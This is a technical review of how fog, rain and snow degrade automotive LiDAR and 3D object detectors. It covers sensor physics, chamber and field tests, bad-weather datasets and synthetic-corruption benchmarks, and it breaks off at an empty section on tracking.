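# LiDAR Perception in Fog and Snow: Simulating Weather, Removing Noise and Measuring Robustness

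## How LiDAR works and what fog, rain and snow do to it

LiDAR, short for light detection and ranging, measures distance with laser light. A LiDAR on a car's roof or bumper sends out rapid infrared pulses and times their echoes to build a three-dimensional picture of the street. The picture is accurate to a few centimetres, and the sensor works equally well by day and night. Most driverless vehicles in commercial service carry one alongside cameras and radars, and a neural network uses its output to find cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Fog, rain and snow weaken the echoes from real objects and add false ones, while most networks are trained on recordings made in clear weather. Engineers therefore add simulated weather to those recordings before training, or delete the false echoes before the data reach the network. How much either method can help depends first on how the weather affects a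 laser pulse.

### From pulse to point

Light travels to the target and back, so the range is R = cΔt/2, where c is the speed of light and Δt is the delay between sending the pulse and receiving its echo. An echo from a car 30 m away arrives after 200 nanoseconds. The range and the direction of the beam give one point in space, and a full scan collects many thousands of these into a point cloud. The Velodyne HDL-64, which recorded the best-known fog dataset, stacks 64 lasers in a spinning head and produces about 1.3 million points a second.

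Every point also has an intensity, the recorded strength of the returned pulse. Echo power falls with the square of the distance and rises with the reflectivity of the surface. *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (Li, Duthon and colleagues, 2020) describes the intensity scale of a common sensor, the Velodyne UltraPuck, which corrects for distance. Values up to 100 stand for surfaces that scatter light in all directions, such as cloth or asphalt, and values from 101 to 255 stand for retroreflectors, such as number plates and traffic signs, which send light straight back. *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter, 2019) points out that the calculation is proprietary. Other makers also use other scales, so an intensity of 40 from one brand may not mean the same as 40 from another.

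The receiver rarely gets a single echo. A laser beam widens as it travels, so one pulse can hit the edge of a branch, pass through drizzle and end on a wall, and the returning signal then has several peaks. Electronics inside the sensor pick out the peaks that rise above the noise and discard the rest of the signal. Many LiDARs output only the *strongest* return, which is the highest peak. Some can also output the *last* return, which arrives latest and so comes from farthest away. On a clear day the two are usually the same point.

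### Attenuation and backscatter

Fog changes the returned signal in two ways, which *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2021) treats separately. Attenuation shrinks the peak from the target, because droplets scatter and absorb light on its way there and back. Backscatter adds a peak at the wrong range, because droplets scatter some of the light back to the sensor.

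In uniform fog, a fraction exp(−αR) of the light survives a path of length R, where α is the attenuation coefficient, measured per metre. A LiDAR pulse travels to the target and back, so for a target at distance R the fraction is exp(−2αR). A standard measure of visibility is the meteorological optical range (MOR), the distance over which a beam falls to 5% of its strength. Setting exp(−α × MOR) to 0.05 gives MOR = ln(20)/α, or about 3/α. The table shows how much of a target's clear-weather echo remains in fog.

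| α (per metre) | MOR | Target at 10 m | Target at 30 m | Target at 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 300 m | 82% | 55% | 30% |
| 0.03 | about 100 m | 55% | 17% | 2.7% |
| 0.06 | about 50 m | 30% | 2.7% | 0.07% |

In the thickest of these fogs a car at 30 m sends back 2.7% of its usual power, although a driver could still make it out. A target that stands exactly at the MOR returns 5% of 5%, a quarter of one per cent. (Instruments that measure MOR use visible light and LiDARs use infrared, but Bijelic and colleagues cite laboratory work in which attenuation between 600 and 1500 nanometres did not depend on wavelength once visibility fell below 500 m.)

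Every metre of fog scatters a little light back to the sensor, but most of this backscatter comes from close by, where the light has the shortest way back. Hahner and colleagues calculate the whole received signal and show a case in which the peak from the fog is higher than the peak from a solid object at 30 m. A sensor that outputs only the strongest return then places a point in the fog a few metres ahead and misses the object. Such a false point is called a *weather point*.

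Whether a false echo from fog appears in a scan depends on what stands behind the fog. In a real foggy scan that Hahner and colleagues examine, a hill rises on the left of the road and open land lies behind a guardrail on the right. The hill's echo is stronger than that of the fog in front of it. The open land returns no such echo, so points from the fog form a half circle around that side of the car. The same fog therefore gives a different pattern in a narrow street than on a motorway embankment.

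With peak detection, an echo that fog gradually weakens can be lost entirely. *Fog-FWL* (Ikeda, Oishi et al., 2026) measured how often this happens, using a LiDAR that outputs the full curve of photon counts, which commercial sensors don't provide, and a machine that blew fog between the sensor and cars 10 to 20 m away. When the cars' echoes kept 40 to 70% of their strength in clear air, the car was the strongest peak on only 26.4% of the rays aimed at it, and among the three strongest on 65.8%. Below 40%, these figures fell to 11.6% and 34.9%. At 15 m a LiDAR receives far more power than it needs, so losing half should be harmless, and most of the missed echoes must be due to backscatter. The set-up makes backscatter especially damaging because the fog hung in a bank directly in front of the cars. The sensor's detectors also can't register another photon for a moment after each count, so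 early light from the fog can suppress the later echo from the car.

Using the last return instead of the strongest helps only partly in fog, even though the fog's peak arrives before the object's. In chamber tests by Bijelic and colleagues, the last returns matched the clear-weather scan better than the strongest did, but the greatest distance at which a test board stayed visible hardly changed. Hahner and colleagues still find many weather points among the last returns of real foggy scans. If the object's echo is too weak to distinguish from noise, the last peak also comes from fog.

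### Fog, rain, spray and snow

Fog droplets measure roughly 1 to 40 micrometres, according to *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset with graded fog. They are so small and numerous that a LiDAR beam hits them all along its path, so a single value of α describes uniform fog well. Radar at 77 GHz passes through fog with almost no loss because its waves, at about 4 mm long, are far larger than the droplets. However, the longer wavelength also gives radar a much coarser picture.

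Raindrops are far larger and fewer than fog droplets, so a pulse either hits one or misses, and the weather points are scattered singly through the air instead of forming a shell around the car. Rain also changes quickly. In *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Conditions on Automotive Lidar Sensors*, Linnhoff, Hofrichter and colleagues (2022) recorded a rain rate that went from 4 mm an hour to over 10 and back within 20 seconds, and the number of false points from one sensor rose and fell with it. Labelling a whole recording "moderate rain" hides these changes. A wet surface also looks darker than a dry one because a thin film of water weakens its diffuse reflection. Li and colleagues count this as a second way, besides attenuation, that bad weather shortens a LiDAR's range. On a wet road, whole patches of ground can be missing from the scan.

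*Survey on LiDAR Perception in Adverse Weather Conditions* (Dreissig, Scheuble and colleagues, 2023) reports from dedicated experiments that the road spray thrown up by tyres gathers in clusters. A compact cloud of points travelling behind a lorry looks much more like a vehicle than scattered raindrops do.

Snowflakes also cause backscatter and attenuation, and they block the view of objects behind them. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026) criticises physical simulations for modelling the flakes in the air but neglecting the snow that settles on cars and verges and changes their shape. Ice can weaken the echo from an object and reduce the number of points recorded from it. For this reason, TechWorks' *Evaluating the impact of temperature and ice accumulation for lidar* considered heating the targets on its outdoor range in Scotland. In severe cold, the sensor itself may freeze.

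TechWorks' *The Effect of Snow on LiDAR Performance* (2026) uses a field recording from February 2024 to compare 30 seconds of heavy snowfall with clear weather in an unchanged scene. Both the average range and the average intensity were lower in the snow. Flakes may have replaced distant points with near, faint ones, the objects' own echoes may have weakened, or both. Averages over a whole scan are not enough to tell which happened.

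### What sensor tests have measured

Much of the quantitative evidence on fog comes from the French research centre Cerema's 30 m chamber in Clermont-Ferrand. Nozzles fill it with droplets and an instrument tracks the visibility. Bijelic and colleagues placed four 905 nm LiDARs there and moved a board with 90% reflectivity away from them. When visibility was below 40 m, every sensor lost the board before it was 25 m away. They note that even these ranges are optimistic, because the board got wet and reflected like a weak mirror towards the sensors.

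Few things on a road reflect 90% of the light that hits them. Li and colleagues let fog in the same chamber thin out slowly and noted the visibility at which the UltraPuck first gave the right range for each target. They fitted a statistical model to these data. It predicts that, at 25 m, the sensor needs about 135 m of visibility for a very dark surface and about 14 m for the brightest retroreflector. The 135 m figure is rough, since the model's average error for such dark targets at that distance is 22 m or more, but the raw scans also show more reflective surfaces appearing first. A car's number plate appeared first and its tyres and windows last. At 15 m in 40 m visibility, the darker lower half of the dummy pedestrian barely showed up, so fog changes an object's shape in the point cloud before it removes the object.

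Results vary as much between sensor models as between targets. In *A Quantitative Analysis of Point Clouds from Automotive Lidars*, Montalban, Reymann and colleagues (2021) aimed five LiDARs, one at a time, at a 1 m board of 80% reflectivity, 23 m away in the Cerema chamber. The table gives the number of points as a percentage of the number on the board in clear air. Two of the sensors can output several returns per pulse, so their false points can exceed 100%.

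| Sensor | Wavelength | Visibility at which the board first appears | Points on the board at 80 m visibility | False points in front of the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Livox Horizon | 905 nm | 30 m | 100% | 10%, rising to 30% as fog thins |
| AEye 4SightM | 1550 nm | 30 m | 100% | about 200% from 30 m visibility on |
| Ouster OS1-128 | 850 nm | 40 m | 100% | almost 70%, falling to 0 as fog thins |
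| Cepton 860 | 905 nm | 50 m | 100% | almost none |
| Velodyne VLP-32 | 905 nm | 50 m | about 75% | about 125%, up to 160% |

By the round-trip law, a target 23 m away returns about 1% of its clear-air echo at 30 m visibility and about 6% at 50 m. The best sensors in the table therefore needed roughly a sixth as much relative signal as the worst.

The evidence on whether 905 nm or 1550 nm LiDARs work better in bad weather is mixed. Eye-safety rules allow a laser to emit more power at 1550 nm, which Dreissig and colleagues think gives that wavelength an advantage in heavy fog. Zhan and Northrop, in *Impact of Fog Particles on 1.55 μm Automotive LiDAR Sensor Performance*, found that a 1550 nm LiDAR could still measure its target in a chamber with less than 6 m of visibility. The AEye, also at 1550 nm, was the steadiest of the five sensors in artificial rain, but the Livox, at 905 nm, did at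 least as well in fog. Water also absorbs more light at 1550 nm, and heavy snow appeared to affect the 1550 nm sensor more in the TechWorks recordings. Zhang, Carballo and colleagues (2021), in *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions*, list the limitations of 1550 nm LiDARs among their main conclusions. The commercial sensors in these comparisons also differ in power, optics, number of returns and internal filtering, so a buyer learns more from a test of the actual model than from its wavelength.

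Chambers have their own faults. In Montalban and colleagues' rain tests, most of the sensors did worse at 20 mm an hour than at 120, because the nozzles for the lowest rate produced fine droplets that hung in the air like fog, while those for the highest produced something closer to real rain. A curve of performance against rain rate from that chamber would therefore partly reflect the differences between nozzles. The chamber's fog was also uneven, and its walls gave almost every beam a solid surface to hit, so many of the points that weather would produce in the open did not appear.

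Linnhoff and colleagues left three LiDARs on an airfield in Darmstadt for six months from October 2021. In natural fog, a Velodyne VLP-16 recorded almost no false points caused by the weather. Nearly all of an Ouster's false points were within half a metre of the sensor, and 95% of a Blickfeld's were between 3 m and 10 m away. In very heavy rain, the share of the Blickfeld's beams with a false point exceeded 20%, while the Velodyne's highest median share was about 0.15%. A rule for removing false points that works for one sensor may therefore be useless for another.

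In the Darmstadt measurements, detections of boards at 50 to 66 m began to drop steeply at a visibility of around 2000 m, although by the round-trip law more than 80% of the echo should remain. Perhaps the boards, at 50% reflectivity, were already near the limit of what these sensors could detect, so a small loss was enough. Or the visibility reading, a one-minute average from a single spot, may not have matched the fog along the beam. In either case, MOR alone does not predict what a given LiDAR will detect.

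Newer hardware has not removed the problem. In the talk *Challenges of Automotive Perception Under Adverse Visibility Conditions for Automatic Driving Systems*, Ritter (2025), who co-authored the four-sensor chamber test, reported that conventional sensors still degraded strongly in 2024 tests, as they had in 2016. In one foggy scene, neither the LiDAR nor an ordinary camera could detect pedestrians about 30 m from the vehicle. Ritter was arguing for a rival device, a gated camera that opens its shutter only after the light from nearby fog has passed, and presented the scene as an illustration, without a failure rate.

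### What a detector outputs and how to score it

A detector is a neural network that takes a point cloud and outputs boxes, each with a position, a size, a heading, a label such as "car" and a confidence score. To decide whether a box is right, evaluators compare it with one drawn by a human annotator. They use intersection over union (IoU), which is the volume the two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. If a car is 4 m long and 2 m wide, and the predicted box is the right size but 1 m too far forward, the overlap seen from above is 6 square metres and the union is 10, so the IoU is 0.6. Benchmarks often require 0.7 for cars, so this box would count as wrong even though the detector found the car. With an error of half a metre, the IoU is 0.78 and the box passes.

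Average precision (AP) scores a detector's boxes with a single number from 0 to 100. Evaluators sort the boxes from most to least confident and, after each one, calculate precision (the share of boxes so far that are right) and recall (the share of real objects found so far). AP is the average, over all levels of recall from 0 to 1, of the best precision the detector reaches at that recall or higher. Levels it never reaches count as zero. If a scene has four cars and the detector finds only three, recall stops at 0.75, so AP can be at most 75.

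| Case | Boxes, most confident first | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | right, right, wrong, right, wrong | 69 |
| Fog hides the third car | right, right, wrong, wrong | 50 |
| Fog adds a phantom with top confidence | wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong | 48 |

In the first row, precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5 and 0.75 from there to a recall of 0.75, so AP is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.69. The other two rows have almost the same AP, though one vehicle would fail to brake for a car and the other would brake with nothing in its way. A phantom detection at the bottom of the list would not have lowered AP.

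A vehicle that misses a pedestrian may run them over, and one that detects a phantom obstacle may brake hard in front of following traffic. Detectors at railway level crossings need to avoid the same two errors. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (Yan and Bengtsson, 2026) explains that they should ignore fog, falling snow and heavy rain but still catch anything the size of a person. Requiring more confidence before a vehicle reacts reduces false alarms, but it also makes the vehicle more likely to miss pedestrians who return a weak signal.

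A detector could learn some of this from examples, but few exist. Dreissig and colleagues found that most LiDAR benchmarks were recorded in favourable weather. Bad-weather scans are hard to collect because a test car has to be out when the weather occurs. They are also hard to label, because annotators must draw boxes in noisy scans where they often cannot tell clutter from a real reflection. Two public datasets with labelled bad-weather scans, one for snow and one mainly for fog, appeared in 2020. A year later, Hahner and colleagues judged that there were enough foggy scans to test a detector but still too few to train one.

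## Measuring how much a detector trained in clear weather loses

The robustness gap is a detector's AP in clear weather minus its AP in bad weather. To measure it, a tester runs one trained network with fixed weights on labelled scans from both conditions. The size of the gap depends on choices the tester makes beforehand, and published figures often differ in several of these choices at once.

### Setting up the test

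Detectors lose accuracy with a different LiDAR or in a different country, as well as in bad weather, so the training scans, clear test scans and bad-weather test scans should all come from the same sensor on similar roads. In their fog tests, Hahner and colleagues trained every detector from scratch on 3,469 clear scans from the same dataset as the foggy ones. They trained each network for 80 passes through the data and kept the version that did best on another 781 clear scans. Choosing the version that did best in fog would have tuned the detector to fog, even without training on foggy scans.

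The tester then needs a rule for what counts as a correct box. Most work follows KITTI, a clear-weather driving dataset from 2012, which requires an IoU of 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists. Hahner and colleagues relaxed these thresholds to 0.5 and 0.25 in their fog paper. They explain in the supplement that no detector scored above about 24 on cars in dense fog under the official thresholds, and they argue that a rough detection in bad weather is worth more than none. That is a reasonable view of safety, but relaxing the thresholds changes the measured loss, so it is best to report results under both sets.

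KITTI grades objects as easy, moderate or hard by how large they look in the camera image and how much of them is hidden. Papers usually quote the moderate grade, which includes the easy objects. These grades don't account for weather. Attenuation and backscatter depend on distance, so reporting AP by distance band is more informative than adding another difficulty grade. Papers should also report the number of labelled objects used to compute each score.

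### Datasets recorded in bad weather

Seeing Through Fog (STF) comes closest to what this procedure needs. Its recording car covered more than 10,000 km in northern Europe, according to *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025). The main LiDAR was a Velodyne HDL-64E, the same model used to record KITTI. STF has separate test sets for clear weather (1,847 scans), light fog (946) and dense fog (786), and another 3,916 snowy scans. Annotators drew boxes only within the view of one forward-facing camera, so STF cannot be used to test detection of traffic beside or behind the car.

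*Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (Pitropov, Garcia and colleagues, 2020) describes 75 winter drives around Waterloo, Ontario. The dataset (CADC) has boxes in 7,000 scans, taken about 300 milliseconds apart, so neighbouring scans show almost the same scene. Its 281,941 car boxes are less varied than their number suggests, because more than two thirds enclose parked cars, often the same car many times, and all the drives took place on three days. Only 265 boxes contain a bicycle with a rider. Every drive is classed as having at least light snowfall, so CADC provides no clear-weather score against which to measure a detector's loss in snow.

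*DSOR* (Kurup and Bos, 2021) presents the Winter Adverse Driving Dataset (WADS), recorded in harsher weather in Michigan's Upper Peninsula. Kurup and Bos wanted conditions severe enough to change how an experienced driver drives, and they judged that STF had none. In one scene, with snow falling at 1.5 cm an hour, a simple clustering algorithm missed two oncoming vehicles behind the flakes. WADS labels every point with one of 22 classes, including falling snow and settled snow. (The paper reports 3.6 billion labelled points in "over 7 GB" of data. That count looks doubtful, because at KITTI's 16 bytes a point, 7 GB holds fewer than half a billion.) Point labels are useful for testing denoisers, but measuring a detector's AP requires bounding boxes, which WADS-3D has since added.

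Newer datasets mostly rework older recordings. In *Robust Single Object Tracking in LiDAR Point Clouds under Adverse Weather Conditions*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) created CADC-SOT by cutting CADC into 7,375 tracks, each following one car or pedestrian. *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) presents a suite of clear-weather scans converted to rain or snow, and benchmarks the snowy ones against real CADC scans.

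| Dataset | LiDAR | Size | Weather | Labels | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STF | 64 channels | 12,997 scans | Clear, light and dense fog, snow | 3D boxes | Front view only, few cyclists |
| CADC | 32 channels | 7,000 scans | Four levels of snowfall | 3D boxes | No clear weather, three days of driving |
| WADS | 64 channels | Over 7 GB of labelled scans | Moderate to severe snow | A class for every point | No boxes |
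| CADC-SOT | 32 channels | 7,375 tracks | Four levels of snowfall | Boxes followed over time | Omits targets with fewer than 10 points |
| LADS | Several | A suite of converted datasets | Generated rain and snow | Boxes from the clear originals | No real weather in the converted scans |

For a clear-trained detector's loss in real fog, that leaves STF.

### Losses in fog

Hahner and colleagues tested five detectors, which differ mainly in how they organise the point cloud. PointPillars, the fastest design, sorts points into vertical columns. SECOND and Part-A² use small cubes called voxels, PointRCNN works on the raw points, and PV-RCNN combines voxels with raw points. The table gives AP for cars of moderate difficulty at an IoU of 0.5.

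| Detector | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Gap, clear to dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 77.05 | 70.17 | 46.00 | 31.1 |
| PointRCNN | 76.52 | 71.48 | 45.03 | 31.5 |
| SECOND | 75.20 | 70.07 | 42.99 | 32.2 |
| Part-A² | 73.79 | 65.88 | 38.15 | 35.6 |
| PointPillars | 74.64 | 68.47 | 35.23 | 39.4 |

Detectors trained in clear weather lose 5 to 8 points in light fog and 31 to 39 in dense fog. The gap between the best and worst detectors grows from 3.3 points in clear weather to almost 11 in dense fog. PointPillars scores higher than Part-A² in clear weather but lower in dense fog. A developer might choose PointPillars for its speed because it scores only two or three points below PV-RCNN in clear weather, but that gap is much larger in fog.

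The measured loss depends on the IoU threshold. At KITTI's stricter threshold of 0.7, PV-RCNN's AP is 43.02 in clear weather, 37.69 in light fog and 22.07 in dense fog. The drop from clear weather to dense fog is 21 points, compared with 31 at the looser threshold, but the share of AP lost is larger, at 49% compared with 40%. Fog therefore hides some cars and also makes the boxes around the others less accurate. A stricter threshold leaves less AP to lose, so a report that gives the drop in points without the clear-weather score can mislead.

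Some detections fail the strict 0.7 threshold because of errors in height. Comparing boxes from above, which ignores the vertical dimension, raises PV-RCNN's score at that threshold to 61.98 in clear weather and 35.69 in dense fog, but the loss is still 42%. This comparison is arguably closer to what a vehicle needs, because braking decisions depend more on where a car stands on the road than on whether its box is 10 cm too tall.

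In dense fog, a car's KITTI difficulty grade makes little difference to how well PV-RCNN detects it. At an IoU of 0.5, the detector scores 79.61 on easy cars in clear weather and 71.03 when hard cars are included. In dense fog, it scores 45.03 and 45.08. The grades describe the view from a camera, and something else evidently determines which cars the detector misses in fog. Distance is the obvious candidate, but the fog results aren't broken down by distance.

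There is much less evidence for pedestrians and cyclists. The dense-fog test set contains 1,186 cars, 490 pedestrians and only 28 cyclists. Detecting one more or one fewer cyclist changes recall by 3.6 percentage points, so PV-RCNN's cyclist score of 24.63 in dense fog is very weak evidence. Its pedestrian score there, 41.92 at the lenient IoU threshold of 0.25, is based on a usable sample. But Hahner and colleagues give clear-weather and light-fog scores only for cars, so their tables don't show the robustness gap for pedestrians and cyclists, the people most at risk from a missed detection.

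### Losses in snow

In *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection*, Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2022) ran a similar experiment on the snowy part of STF. They averaged each detector's scores over three training runs and used KITTI's strict threshold for cars. PV-RCNN, trained only on clear weather, scores 45.36 in clear weather, 41.13 in light snow and 39.69 in heavy snow. Across seven detectors, the drop between clear weather and heavy snow ranges from 5.1 points for PointRCNN to 7.4 for PointPillars, again the weakest.

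Three quarters of PV-RCNN's drop in score already occurs in light snow. Even a little snow may cause most of the drop, or snowy drives may differ from clear ones in other ways that also lower the score. The second possibility needs a separate check.

The snow results do have distance bands:

| Detector | Distance | Clear | Heavy snow | Gap | Share of AP lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 0–30 m | 72.34 | 65.05 | 7.3 | 10% |
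| PV-RCNN | 30–50 m | 42.48 | 36.14 | 6.3 | 15% |
| PV-RCNN | 50–80 m | 10.53 | 8.03 | 2.5 | 24% |
| PointPillars | 0–30 m | 64.02 | 52.45 | 11.6 | 18% |
| PointPillars | 30–50 m | 35.76 | 27.31 | 8.5 | 24% |
| PointPillars | 50–80 m | 8.01 | 5.59 | 2.4 | 30% |

Snow lowers AP by the most points close to the car, but by the largest share of the clear-weather score far away. Beyond 50 m, AP is so low even in clear weather that it cannot fall by many points, and the detectors' boxes at 60 m are unreliable with or without snow. Most summaries quote the single figure for 0 to 80 m, which hides how the loss varies with distance.

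### What "heavy" snow means

Hahner and colleagues labelled snowy scans "light" or "heavy" using the denoiser DROR, without measuring snowfall directly. DROR deletes points that have too few neighbours within a search radius, which it widens with distance because LiDAR points lie farther apart there. They counted how many points DROR would delete from a box 10 m long, 2 m wide and 2 m high in front of the car. A scan with 10 to 79 such points is light snowfall, and one with 80 or more is heavy.

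Pitropov and colleagues used the same approach for CADC, but their box surrounds the sensor and is 8 m long, 8 m wide and 13 m high. Their classes are light (25 to 249 points), medium (250 to 499), heavy (500 to 749) and extreme (750 to 1,500). They assigned one level to each drive, whereas the STF classes apply to individual scans. Because the two datasets use different LiDARs and boxes with different volumes and positions, "heavy" in one has no fixed relation to "heavy" in the other.

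The count is also a rough measure of snow. When Kurup and Bos tested DROR on 100 scans from WADS, it removed 91.9% of the snow points, but 28.5% of the points it deleted were something else, such as twigs or wires. A count taken within a few metres of the sensor mainly measures backscatter and does not directly measure how much the snow weakens the echo of a car at 50 m. The large differences between sensor models in natural rain and fog suggest that two sensors in the same snowfall could be assigned to different classes simply because one suppresses more false points internally.

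### Why the fog and snow scores do not line up

At an IoU threshold of 0.7, PV-RCNN scores 22.07 in dense fog and 39.69 in heavy snow, so it performs worse in the fog. The headline fog score of 46.00 is higher than the snow score only because it uses a threshold of 0.5.

Even with equal thresholds, other differences remain. The fog figures come from one selected version of each network and the snow figures from the mean of three training runs. The clear test sets differ slightly too, with 1,847 scans in one paper and 1,816 in the other. The clear-weather scores show how much such details matter, since both papers tested five of the same detectors on moderate cars at the same threshold:

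| Detector | Clear AP, fog paper | Clear AP, snow paper |
|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 43.02 | 45.36 |
| PointRCNN | 43.85 | 41.79 |
| Part-A² | 40.89 | 42.81 |
| SECOND | 40.09 | 42.10 |
| PointPillars | 39.07 | 38.24 |

The same architecture's score can rise or fall by two points on practically the same data, and PointRCNN drops from first place to fourth. Differences of a point or two between results from separate papers should therefore be disregarded.

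The detectors lose 21 points in dense fog and 6 in heavy snow, a difference far too large for this kind of noise to explain. STF's dense fog is therefore harder for these detectors than its heavy snow. This doesn't settle whether fog in general is harder than snow, because fog levels are defined by visibility and snow levels by a count of deleted LiDAR points, with no way to convert between the two scales.

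### Adding artificial weather to clear scans

Real test sets are small, and their clear and bad-weather scans show different streets. Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, add that these datasets usually come from different cities, vehicles and sensors than the large training sets, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the weather. They instead corrupt clear scans by computer. The original bounding boxes stay valid, testers can compare each foggy scan with the clear scan it was made from, and they can make the fog as thick as they want.

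Dong and colleagues defined 27 corruptions, each with five levels of severity, and applied them to the validation scans of three large driving datasets, KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo, to create KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C. Snow, rain, fog and strong sunlight are the four weather corruptions. The others include missing points, random noise, deformed objects and errors in correcting for the vehicle's own motion. The five fog levels in KITTI-C have attenuation coefficients from 0.005 to 0.06 per metre, or visibilities from about 600 m down to 50 m. The snow and rain levels run from 0.2 to 7.29 mm an hour. The two highest snow levels exceed the typical range of snowfall, which Hahner and colleagues put at 0 to 2.5 mm an hour.

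*Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is a similar benchmark with eight corruptions at three levels. Three of the corruptions concern weather (fog, snow and wet ground). It simulates wet ground by weakening the ground's echoes and deleting those that fall below the sensor's noise. Its corrupted datasets have the same names as the other benchmark's, KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, so a "KITTI-C score" is ambiguous unless the benchmark is also named.

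The two benchmarks also summarise robustness in different ways. Dong and colleagues average AP over all corruptions and levels, and also calculate the share of clear AP that a detector loses. Kong and colleagues calculate a *corruption error*, which is the sum of 1 − AP over the three levels (with AP as a fraction) divided by the same sum for a reference detector, CenterPoint. Their *resilience rate* is the mean AP over the three levels divided by the clear AP.

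An invented example shows why both measures are needed. Detector A scores 80 in clear weather and 70, 60 and 50 at the three fog levels. Detector B scores 60 in clear weather and 50, 45 and 40 in fog. The reference detector scores 60, 50 and 40 in the same fog. A's corruption error is (0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5) / (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6) = 0.8 and B's is 1.1, so A makes fewer errors in fog. Yet both have a resilience rate of 75%, because the rate is the mean fog score divided by the clear-weather score, and a poor clear-weather score raises it.

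Kong and colleagues tested 34 networks, some that draw boxes and others that label every point. The more accurate networks usually had lower corruption errors, but their resilience rates were no higher and sometimes lower. Progress on clear-weather leaderboards had therefore improved scores on corrupted scans without making the networks less sensitive to corruption. Dong and colleagues likewise found that accuracy on corrupted data closely follows accuracy on clean data. In their tests, motion corruptions reduced accuracy more than weather did.

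Weather counts for little in both summary scores. In Dong and colleagues' KITTI-C, fog, rain and snow make up only three of the 19 corruptions that apply to a LiDAR-only detector. A detector can move up the overall ranking because it tolerates stretched or rotated cars. For winter driving, the separate fog, rain and snow columns are more useful than the average.

### Whether synthetic rankings hold in real weather

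Five detectors appear in both Dong and colleagues' KITTI-C and the tests on real STF scans. The next table gives their results for cars at an IoU of 0.7. The KITTI-C scores are for easy cars, averaged over the five levels, and the STF scores are for moderate cars, so only the order of the detectors within each column matters.

| Detector | Real dense fog (STF) | Synthetic fog (KITTI-C) | Real heavy snow (STF) | Synthetic snow (KITTI-C) |
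|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 22.1 | 89.2 | 39.7 | 73.1 |
| PointRCNN | 22.8 | 85.0 | 36.7 | 71.9 |
| SECOND | 18.9 | 85.6 | 36.1 | 73.1 |
| Part-A² | 18.6 | 79.7 | 36.6 | 57.6 |
| PointPillars | 13.3 | 74.3 | 30.9 | 56.0 |

PV-RCNN is first or close to it in every column and PointPillars is always last, but the ranking between them is not consistent. In synthetic snow, Part-A² trails SECOND by more than 15 points and does hardly better than PointPillars. In real heavy snow, it is level with SECOND and almost 6 points ahead of PointPillars. A team that rejected Part-A² because of its KITTI-C snow score would therefore have rejected it for a weakness that does not appear in real snow.

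The benchmark also ranks fog and snow in the opposite order from STF. On KITTI-C, PV-RCNN loses 3% of its AP on easy cars in fog and 21% in snow. On STF, it loses 49% of its AP on moderate cars in dense fog and 12.5% in heavy snow. KITTI-C's fog result looks gentler than its worst case because it averages over mild levels, while its snow levels go beyond the usual range. "Fog" and "snow" therefore describe different amounts of weather in the two sources, and a severity level is meaningful only within its own benchmark.

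For pedestrians, the synthetic fog instead overstates the loss. PV-RCNN's score on moderate pedestrians drops from 54.49 in clean KITTI scans to 0.67 in foggy ones, but in real dense fog, at the same IoU of 0.5, it still scores 15.13 on pedestrians. The 0.67 is an average over five fog levels, so the score at the mildest level can be at most about 3.4. Visibility at that level is 600 m, and a pedestrian 20 m away still returns 82% of the usual echo. Fog that thin cannot make people disappear from a LiDAR scan, so the near-zero score must come from how the benchmark makes its fog or from how the trained network reacts to some side effect of it.

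The choice of simulator can matter more than the amount of snow. KITTI-C and nuScenes-C use the same five snowfall rates but generate the flakes with different programs. PointPillars loses 36% of its AP on easy cars in KITTI-C's snow, while its overall score in nuScenes-C's snow falls only from 46.86 to 46.67. The datasets also use different metrics, and the nuScenes metric is more lenient about the exact shape of a box, but that difference is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

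Dong and colleagues defend their synthetic weather by pointing out that detectors perform consistently on it and on real bad weather. They compare it with the rainy scenes in nuScenes, and LiDAR-only detectors do score similarly on both. CenterPoint's mean AP is 56.1 in synthetic rain and 54.2 in real rain, and two other detectors rank below it in the same order. But CenterPoint also scores 56.0 in sunshine. The real rain in nuScenes barely affects these detectors, so unaltered scans would have passed the same test. A harder test using snow isn't possible because the dataset contains none.

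### Newer detectors

Many recent detectors combine LiDAR with cameras, and their developers still rely on synthetic corruption. *MultiCorrupt* (2024) provides a tool that applies several corruptions, graded by severity, to both the camera images and the LiDAR scans of nuScenes. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) compares detectors on KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, three years after those sets appeared. When a detector also uses a camera, the synthetic weather has to be realistic for both sensors. In Dong and colleagues' comparison of synthetic and real rain, the mismatch was much larger for camera-only detectors than for LiDAR ones.

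Tests on real weather are still secondary. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* uses KITTI-C's rain, fog and sunlight as its main test and averages AP over the five severity levels, which hides the detector's performance at the most severe. It then adds 442 real foggy samples from *Seeing Through Fog* (STF), with visibilities of 20 to 100 m. Hahner and colleagues used 786 STF scans for dense fog, so the two sets of scores cannot be ranked together. STF is now six years old, and its users still have not agreed on one test set.

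Newer designs show little sign of having closed the performance gap between clear and bad weather. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) reviews denoising, robust training and methods that adapt a detector while it runs, and describes robustness as often still limited once weather has badly degraded the LiDAR geometry. It adds radar to address this.

### Tracking

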